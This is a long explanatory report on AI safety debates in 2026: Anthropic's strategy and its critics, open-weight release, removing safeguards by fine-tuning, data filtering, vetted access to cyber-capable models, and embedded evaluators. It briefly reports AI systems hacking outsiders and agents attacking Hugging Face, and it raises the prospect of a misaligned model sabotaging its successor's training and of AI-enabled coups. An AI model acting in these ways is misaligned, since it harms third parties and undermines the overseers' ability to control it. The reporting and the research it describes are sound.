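| The careful firm bends its rules, so its risk rises to 30% | 32.5% | 2.5 points |

The result is especially sensitive to whether the careful firm stays careful. Evidence on the size of the gap between real companies is weak. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports grades from the Future of Life Institute's safety index for summer 2026, in which Anthropic came top with a C+ and OpenAI got a C. Both got a D+ for existential safety. The grades are for things like governance and disclosure, so they can't be converted into probabilities, but they hardly suggest a wide gap between the two companies.

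For one person choosing a job, all the effects are tiny, and the type of work matters more. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, which makes models more capable. An alignment researcher at the same company might reduce the 20% directly while adding little to the speed of the race. Even that isn't guaranteed, since reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research and ended up helping companies sell chatbots.

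### February: the commitments to pause

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy was supposed to keep the company careful by committing it to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it couldn't give enough assurance that its models were safe. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped those unilateral commitments in the third version of the policy. Calvin also complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside such a policy, which has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

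Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. The argument for this is reasonable, and some of Anthropic's fiercest critics accept part of it. If MIRI is right that a company achieves little by stopping alone, a promise to do so might deprive Anthropic of its influence without making the world safer.

A commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic already had rivals when it promised to pause, and it withdrew the promise as the race sped up. People who opposed joining the race had predicted this. The withdrawal also weakens the race to the top, because companies that copy Anthropic's stricter rules may also copy its looser ones.

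In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic had always fallen short because its policy focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors. In her view, the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Calvin also objects to the change, but wants the old commitments back.

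### September: Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September, Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry after three years of working on pretraining, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that staff at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake for civilisation. Staff at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to reach superintelligence first.

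*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI when he resigned in 2024 reached about 6 million, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, so he had evidently planned the publicity. He had also been at Anthropic for only a few months, which limits how much he could know about it.

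His account became more credible when senior colleagues confirmed it. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees were more concerned. He also said that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only ways to "nudge" them towards better behaviour. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* notes that Hubinger later said he considered today's models low risk and was worried about much more capable ones that might come from recursive self-improvement.

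Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger and about Anthropic's lack of a plan for superintelligence, but Coxon quit and Hubinger stayed. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) attributes the difference to one argument, which Hubinger but not Coxon found a good enough reason to stay: a company that stops will only hand the lead to someone less worried.

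Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after the resignation. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." As paddo points out, they agreed mainly about what the problem was. Coxon thought the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei's plan lets training continue. Coxon also objected to private companies starting the last stage of AI development on their own authority. Paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is too harsh, since Anthropic immediately offered outside evaluators more access and later made a sacrifice by delaying some of its training.

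The two men also disagreed about what Coxon had meant. Amodei told CNN that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic, and Coxon rejected this almost immediately. But Coxon had also said that he didn't think Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety. The two statements are compatible if he objects to the race itself, because a company that is careful today can still help create the pressure that will make it careless later.

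### November: the MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They say the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its own pledges. About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and the organisers counted more than 1,000 by 24 November.

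The signatories are a mixed group. The statement's website names about 90 of them, and roughly a quarter of these work on AI safety, including Soares, now MIRI's president, Max Tegmark, and the leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI. Rumman Chowdhury and Émile Torres, critics of the industry who are closer to AI ethics, also signed. So did Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. The list also includes three Fields medallists, the novelist Joanne Harris and a former prime minister of Nepal.

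Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Constantin (2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*) that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is for the greater good. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), published five days after he signed, distinguishes AI safety from "AI doom". Soares, who signed the same text, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

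The statement's ambiguous wording helped such different people to sign it. The signatories accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken safety bills, so it presumably wants stricter rules. An accelerationist could read the same phrase as a complaint about rules that burden smaller competitors. The statement doesn't say what Anthropic should do instead, or whether anybody should build frontier AI, so, like the 2023 pause letter, it is better evidence of what its signatories dislike than of what they want.

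On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Hendrycks has also claimed that some groups agreed with the statement but were afraid to sign. This is plausible, since some non-profits need access to Anthropic's models for their work and some depend on funders with personal ties to the company. No one named on the website lists a current job at Coefficient Giving, METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research or any of the three best-known frontier companies. But people there may have declined to sign because they thought the statement unfair, so their absence doesn't show that they were afraid. At least one person with a lot to lose did sign. Geoffrey Irving's organisation, Resolution, recently received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant.

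### Anthropic's defence and its sympathetic critics

Amodei had answered many of these charges in October, in a long public reply to Calvin. He said much of what Calvin disliked, such as the spending on chips and computing power, followed from Anthropic's long-held strategy of starting a race to the top, which requires being at the frontier. He admitted some mistakes. One was a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, that blamed a configuration error for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. He also accepted criticism of how the company had handled its draft AI bill.

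He then listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a real commercial cost, including strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a clash with the Pentagon. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list. After the MisAnthropic Statement, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of building AI that puts "safety and humans at the center".

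Amodei's reply is stronger against people who think Anthropic is insincere than against those who think it is sincere but wrong. The list shows that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety is only its marketing. But it doesn't answer the charge about speed, because a company could make every sacrifice on the list and still add more than 7.5 points of risk by making its rivals hurry.

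Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial and doesn't think any of them was a scheme, though he suspects other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He praises Amodei for answering Calvin at length. He finds Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate, and argues that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. What someone thinks of Anthropic depends on how hard they think alignment is. If alignment mainly requires competence and concern for the future, Anthropic could meet those requirements after fixing some of its operations, but being the most careful company won't help much if the problem is far beyond its methods.

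Soares, MIRI's president, is less opposed in principle to building frontier AI than one might expect. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) says he is not confident whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you could do it more safely than the competition. He is sure, though, that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, Anthropic's worst failing is that it hasn't tried hard enough to end the race. Amodei could point to his call for pacing two months before Soares's article, but Soares would want much more from somebody who believes what Amodei says he believes.

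### A split in the community, or a dispute about one company?

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He added that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. They could be right even if Amodei's strategy were working. Suppose the careful firm in the worked example has an 80% chance of leading. It then causes a catastrophe in 0.8 × 20%, or 16%, of cases, and the careless firm does so in 0.2 × 35%, or 7%. The careful firm is more likely to kill everyone because it is more likely to lead. But the total risk is 23%, compared with 35% without the careful firm, provided its presence hasn't sped up the race.

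Some of the anger is certainly about Anthropic specifically. Google DeepMind has been building frontier models for longer, and nobody organised a statement with a thousand signatures against it. Anthropic recruited from the community and described itself as the safe choice, so its critics hold it to promises that other companies never made. A stock market flotation also gave them an obvious occasion to object.

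The argument over whether to help build frontier AI is older than Anthropic, though, and the sides in 2026 are mostly the same as before. MIRI, the pause campaigners and some academics signed. The names on the website do not include current company staff or the effective altruist organisations that evaluate models or develop control methods. But the disagreement is now public, and some people who used to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt no longer do.

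Where people work is a poor guide to what they think. Hubinger's public statements about the danger are as alarming as those of many protesters, and Irving runs the kind of research organisation that Anthropic's supporters would welcome. If Anthropic restored its old commitments to pause, it would probably win back critics like Calvin, who mostly object to its conduct, but PauseAI would still want it to stop.

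## Do its members agree on releasing model weights?

Members of the AI safety community disagree about whether developers should release model weights. They argue mostly about the most capable models, because even strong critics of open release accept it for weaker ones. Outsiders often assume that everyone in the community wants all developers to keep the weights of their best models private, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

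### What a release gives away

Most developers who publish a model's weights withhold the training data and code, so the model is open-weight but not fully open source. People who download the weights can run the model on their own hardware and share copies. Users of a closed model can only send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor for abuse, block an account or withdraw the model.

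Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still get it from somebody who kept a copy. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it, and a person who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason to keep the old one. A developer that is unsure risks less by waiting, because it can still release the weights later.

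The safeguards in an open model are also weak. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of what it knows. This training tends to hide the dangerous knowledge without removing it, and a little more training can bring it back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model from Meta for under $200 of computing. People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they train it on harmless data. According to the summary of Stephen Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, people have deliberately removed the safeguards from 7,000 open models.

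Private weights can still be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights by December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would get a more capable model than the open ones and could remove its safeguards, as with open models.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the harm the release adds beyond what existing tools allow. An open model that explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium, for example, adds little risk if a library book explains it equally well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to assess marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out in six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, then works out how large the risk would be without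 open models and what defences already exist. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of how much risk a release would add, asks how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found too little research on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons to say how large the marginal risk was. They also found that some earlier studies disagreed because they covered different steps and made different assumptions.

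People who agree that evidence is lacking can still disagree about whether to release a model, because they differ on who has to prove what. Those who would release it unless harm has been shown will see the lack of evidence as permission, while those who want proof of safety first will see it as a reason to wait. More research would help only if it produced a clear answer.

Another weakness of the measure, which Bengio and colleagues point out, is that small increases add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 1% a year, and that each of ten releases raises it by 0.2 percentage points over what was already available. Together they triple the chance to 3%, yet each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little. And after one careless release of an open model, a rival that copies it can claim to have added almost no risk.

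### Who would release what

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made a detailed early case for keeping some models closed. They didn't think the models of 2023 were capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, and they accepted that open source had done more good than harm for most software and AI. But they thought this record was a poor guide to future models. Publishing a program's code generally helps people fix its bugs more than it helps people exploit them. But flaws in a model take longer to find and are harder to fix, and an attacker can remove the model's safeguards and train it to gain new abilities.

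One paper concluded that developers should keep some highly capable models closed at first, and might open them later if society became better at coping with the dangers. Auditors and researchers could have special access in the meantime. It also called on governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough, through licences or fines if necessary. The paper has more than 20 authors, who didn't all endorse every claim.

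Toh and Jain are stricter and would never publish the weights of frontier models. They would let anyone download the weights of small models meant for teaching, and would put more conditions on research models as these become more capable.

Others would leave developers free to publish unless somebody shows that a release adds serious risk. In a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla (2024) urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of open models. That year, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, but it wanted the government to be able to monitor open models and act as they improved.

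Some people go further and argue that safety depends on openness. Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". Its 1,821 signatories argue that public access helps independent researchers find harms, and that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. Many of them don't belong to the AI safety community, so their support is little evidence of what its members think. Two of the best known, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, have long dismissed fears of extinction.

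Stella Biderman's signature is better evidence. She works at EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and publishes models for research, and she commented on a draft of the paper by Seger and colleagues. In 2022 she and Connor Leahy helped write a paper introducing GPT-NeoX-20B, an open-source language model. A year later Leahy was arguing for a halt to AGI development. The signatories of Mozilla's statement say they disagree about how developers should release open models, so some of them might not publish a model that could help design a virus.

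Research is a strong argument for releasing weights. Some work on what happens inside a model is impossible without them, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its safety research needs them. Special access for researchers, as Seger and colleagues propose, would meet part of this need. But a company can refuse access, which is a problem if the researcher wants to check the company's claims. People who worry about concentrated power have another reason to dislike this arrangement, because it leaves a few firms in charge of the technology.

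Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, takes the dangers of releasing model weights seriously but still sees a case for it. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025), he estimates that releasing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. But he worries more about an AI takeover that kills most or all of humanity, and he thinks open models could make a takeover less likely by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI.

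If a takeover would kill 8 billion people, a release that cut its probability by one in 80,000 would offset a year of those deaths (100,000 divided by 8 billion). An increase of the same size would double the expected deaths. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the answer depends on whether open models help safety researchers more than they help everyone racing to build stronger AI.

*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similarly mixed position. It recommends a strong presumption in favour of open source, which has been valuable for alignment research, but raises the concern that new weapons will eventually outpace defences. It ranks terrorists as a smaller concern than a state such as North Korea gaining the ability to kill billions of people. A state can afford to retrain a large model, so a safeguard that stops amateurs might not slow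 it down much.

For groups that want a worldwide halt, such as MIRI and PauseAI, release is a secondary question because keeping a superintelligence's weights private wouldn't make it safe. Toh and Jain also set a capability limit beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever the rules on access. Someone could hold this view and still not worry much about open weights for today's models.

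### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

EleutherAI and AISI have worked together on a technical way to ease the conflict, an idea that originally came from Biderman. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make models that had never learned dangerous biology, so that an attacker who removed the safeguards would find little dangerous knowledge.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, a program first searched the text for terms common in papers on dangerous biology and flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. The strong filter discarded every flagged document. A weaker filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those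 it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to what a weapon-maker would need to know. When the prompt didn't list possible answers to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

Next, the researchers attacked their own models by training them on the missing biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training could resist. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid those later safeguards but did not teach the filtered models the missing biology.

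Filtering has serious limits, most of which O'Brien and colleagues discuss. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it the relevant document. Adding one of the later safeguards helped with this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the information. The models were small and not very capable, and the tests measured knowledge of facts. A frontier model might work out some of what the filter had removed.

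10,000 steps is not a large number, either. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues hope that attackers would have more trouble finding good training material, which they think might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. That would be a real obstacle for an amateur, but a government could easily afford it.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon but can be abusive without them. Hacking may be harder still to filter out, because a model that writes secure software has to know how insecure software fails.

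Some companies already use methods of this kind. OpenAI applied several to the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that versions retrained to be dangerous did not reach its threshold for high capability. But the science is young, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) lists 16 unsolved problems.

### The Chinese models

Western developers no longer decide by themselves whether capable open models exist. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most such models are now Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

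In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In longer simulated attacks it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. AISI measured only hacking, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the overall gap at four to eight months.

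Defenders can use this gap to prepare, working with the strongest closed models for a few months before anyone can download a similar model without the controls. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack, appeared in April 2026. If the gap stayed the same, an open model of similar ability would have been due between August and November. However, AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open developers would match such a large jump.

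Hedlin argues on safety grounds that the United States should build safer open models rather than ban open models. A ban would leave the market to Chinese models, which he thinks may be more dangerous, and would make America less credible in talks about common standards. He wants the federal government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet criteria for safety and performance.

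Hedlin is right that an American ban wouldn't remove Chinese models from anyone's computer, but a safer American model wouldn't stop a terrorist from choosing a less safe one. His plan protects people from deliberate misuse only if Chinese developers adopt the same safeguards, which is why he also wants America to share its methods with China, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

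Some Chinese organisations are already working on safeguards. Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, published a joint framework in November. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers judge a model by the most dangerous thing a well-resourced attacker could turn it into. Developers could publish the weights of a model in the green zone, but would restrict or stage the release of one in the yellow zone and suspend the release of one in the red zone. The framework sets a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones because nobody can control an open model after release.

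By their account, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI has an obvious interest in a framework that lets it keep releasing models. The framework also leaves out the danger of humans losing control of AI, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. People who fear rogue AI more than terrorism may find this unconvincing, since no developer can shut down a misbehaving model that thousands of people have copied.

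The Chinese government could stop these releases. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance openness against security. In a July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster infers that officials didn't see an unacceptable risk in the models released so far, but thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests could change their minds.

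### Is AI safety opposed to open source?

The claim that AI safety means opposition to open source is partly true. Seger and colleagues, as well as Toh and Jain, would keep at least some frontier weights private, and the two companies that employ many of the field's best-known researchers do keep some private. Hedlin also cites safety experts who expect a ban on open models "before too long", although they may not want one.

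Not everyone in the AI safety community opposes releasing model weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models, and held back only the dangerous text they had filtered out. Much recent safety work assumes that open models will remain available. Casper calls them "wonderful, terrible and inevitable" in the title of his talk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing their misuse as a shared international interest, and its priorities include tests for worst-case misuse and tools to trace harmful models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects the choice between open and closed models.

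Seger, Kapoor, Bommasani and Casper all helped write the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. The 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations, but it concludes that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. For models that might be, it says developers should not release weights without evaluating the risks, including what the model could do after someone removes its protections. It doesn't specify how much added risk is too much, and it says it is unclear who should be responsible for the harm when someone modifies an open model and misuses it.

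## Do its members agree on who should have access to the most capable models?

A developer that keeps a model's weights private still has to decide who may use the model and who may inspect it. Many people in the AI safety community support some limits on access to models that are unusually good at hacking or biology. They disagree about who should set them, because a rule that keeps a dangerous model from criminals also leaves it with a few companies or a government.

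The loosest way to control access to a model is to sell it to everyone and screen their requests. A classifier, a smaller program that checks each request, can block risky ones or pass them to a weaker model. Stricter developers check customers' identities and record what they do, or supply only organisations they have vetted. Outside evaluators may see more than any customer, including unreleased models and training records. Governments can control access more bluntly by limiting who buys or rents the advanced chips that large models need.

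Developers currently make most decisions about access themselves. Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing the weights of frontier models, would give these decisions to an independent body such as a national AI safety institute. It would judge each system on four factors: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The most worrying factor would determine how strict the rules were. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems, and the operator would log activity on those systems.

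### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known case of vetted access began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company did not plan to release it generally. Instead, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could secure their own systems. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

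Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could before similar models spread.

Anthropic kept models of this class from the general public for nine weeks. On 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it announced Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Such safeguards hinder honest users, because a security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find a vulnerability in a program. In October Anthropic expanded a scheme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with looser filters, and moved the Glasswing partners into it.

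People who follow AI risk disagreed about whether the danger justified the restriction. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought AI had crossed a threshold at which its hacking abilities were "quite scary", and that this made Glasswing necessary. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk. But Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was "50/50" on the question, although his employer, the careers service 80,000 Hours, had published a video expressing alarm about Mythos days after the announcement.

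The sceptic identified a real weakness of restricted release, because the company with the most to gain from the publicity also controls most of the evidence. In this case, some outsiders did test the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities.

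Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them testing exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people saw little difference between the two models because they were looking at tests of an earlier version of Mythos.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned.

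An attacker has to find a flaw and then write code that exploits it. If older models could already find flaws, attackers mainly lacked the exploit code, and writing that code is where Mythos improved most. This is a good argument for keeping Mythos from the public for a while. It also suggests that defenders outside Glasswing could still search for flaws with the models they had, though Epoch thinks Mythos gave fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

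### Who should hold the most capable models?

Glasswing's partners include some of the world's richest companies, and a small software firm that wasn't on the list had to wait for access. Some members of the community worry less about this unfairness than about what exclusive access could do to politics. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats exclusive access as one of three main ways AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could use AI to plan, hack and persuade on a scale that opponents without comparable systems couldn't match. Many guests at the 2026 summit wanted more work on takeovers of this kind.

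Davidson and his colleagues want developers to share the most powerful models with several independent bodies, so that no single group has them to itself. Access would still be vetted rather than open to everybody, but they would judge its success differently. Anthropic asked which organisations could do the most to secure software, whereas they would also ask whether the people with access could stop one another from abusing it.

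Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would spread power more widely. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed defensive accelerationism, or "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease. Everyone could then have some protection without depending on a single guardian. He reported nine online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by a decade or monopolised by one group. The majority chose delay every time, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. His followers probably distrust central authority more than most people do, so the polls are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

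Supporters of vetted access have a good reply on hacking. As Anthropic points out, the abilities that make a model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it useful for fixing flaws, so nobody can release only the defensive abilities. A developer can still share the resulting fixes. Once OpenBSD's maintainers had repaired the old flaw, everyone who installed the update was safer. Glasswing is closer to Buterin's idea than it looks, except that Anthropic and its partners decided whose software to secure first.

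Others think governments should control the most powerful systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would have to take charge of building superintelligence. He thought a start-up couldn't protect its secrets from foreign spies and shouldn't control something so much like a weapon. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that a single project like this would be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power.

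Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some support to their worry. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Anthropic could at least object as a private developer, but if the government had owned the model, the objection would have had to come from inside the government.

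Anthropic prefers something in between. It has offered to help governments assess the risks and suggests that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing.

### Limits on chips

Supporters of chip controls have very different aims. Amodei counts Anthropic's support for export controls among the sacrifices it has made for safety, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting them. Anthropic said in its Glasswing announcement that America and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. Yudkowsky wants to control chips to stop everyone from training the most capable models. In *Time* in 2023, he called on governments to track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, with no exception for governments or armies.

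Export controls could make a worldwide cap harder to negotiate, because a Chinese government that America has held back might see the cap as a way to keep China behind permanently. Supporters of export controls could answer that a country with all the chips it wants has less reason to negotiate. Both arguments are plausible, and nobody has yet tried to negotiate such a cap.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin proposed a control that wouldn't favour any country. He accepted that defensive technology might not be ready if superintelligence arrived within a few years, so as a last resort he suggested that industrial AI chips should stop working unless three international bodies signed a weekly permission. One set of signatures would work for all the chips, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running. But chip makers would have to build the switch into nearly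 every advanced chip, including those made in China, and the control wouldn't work against a country that refused.

### Models that only the companies use

Rules about customer access don't cover models that a company uses only internally. METR has argued since January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage the training of its successor before outsiders had anything to test.

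Until recently, evaluators had to work with little access or information. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June through a remote connection, with a little extra information from the company, and METR's tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In the same month, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but didn't use it.

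The terms improved after Amodei promised employee-like access in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require some redactions.

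Altman made the same promise as Amodei. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain the conditions the two groups accepted. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes all four projects.

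| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to subvert controls | Two reports. OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
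| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models, internal tests and transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers, who help to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

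Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily, but said it fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its own access isn't "employee-like". Its staff will examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it, and the public has no other way to learn about such models. The complete report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

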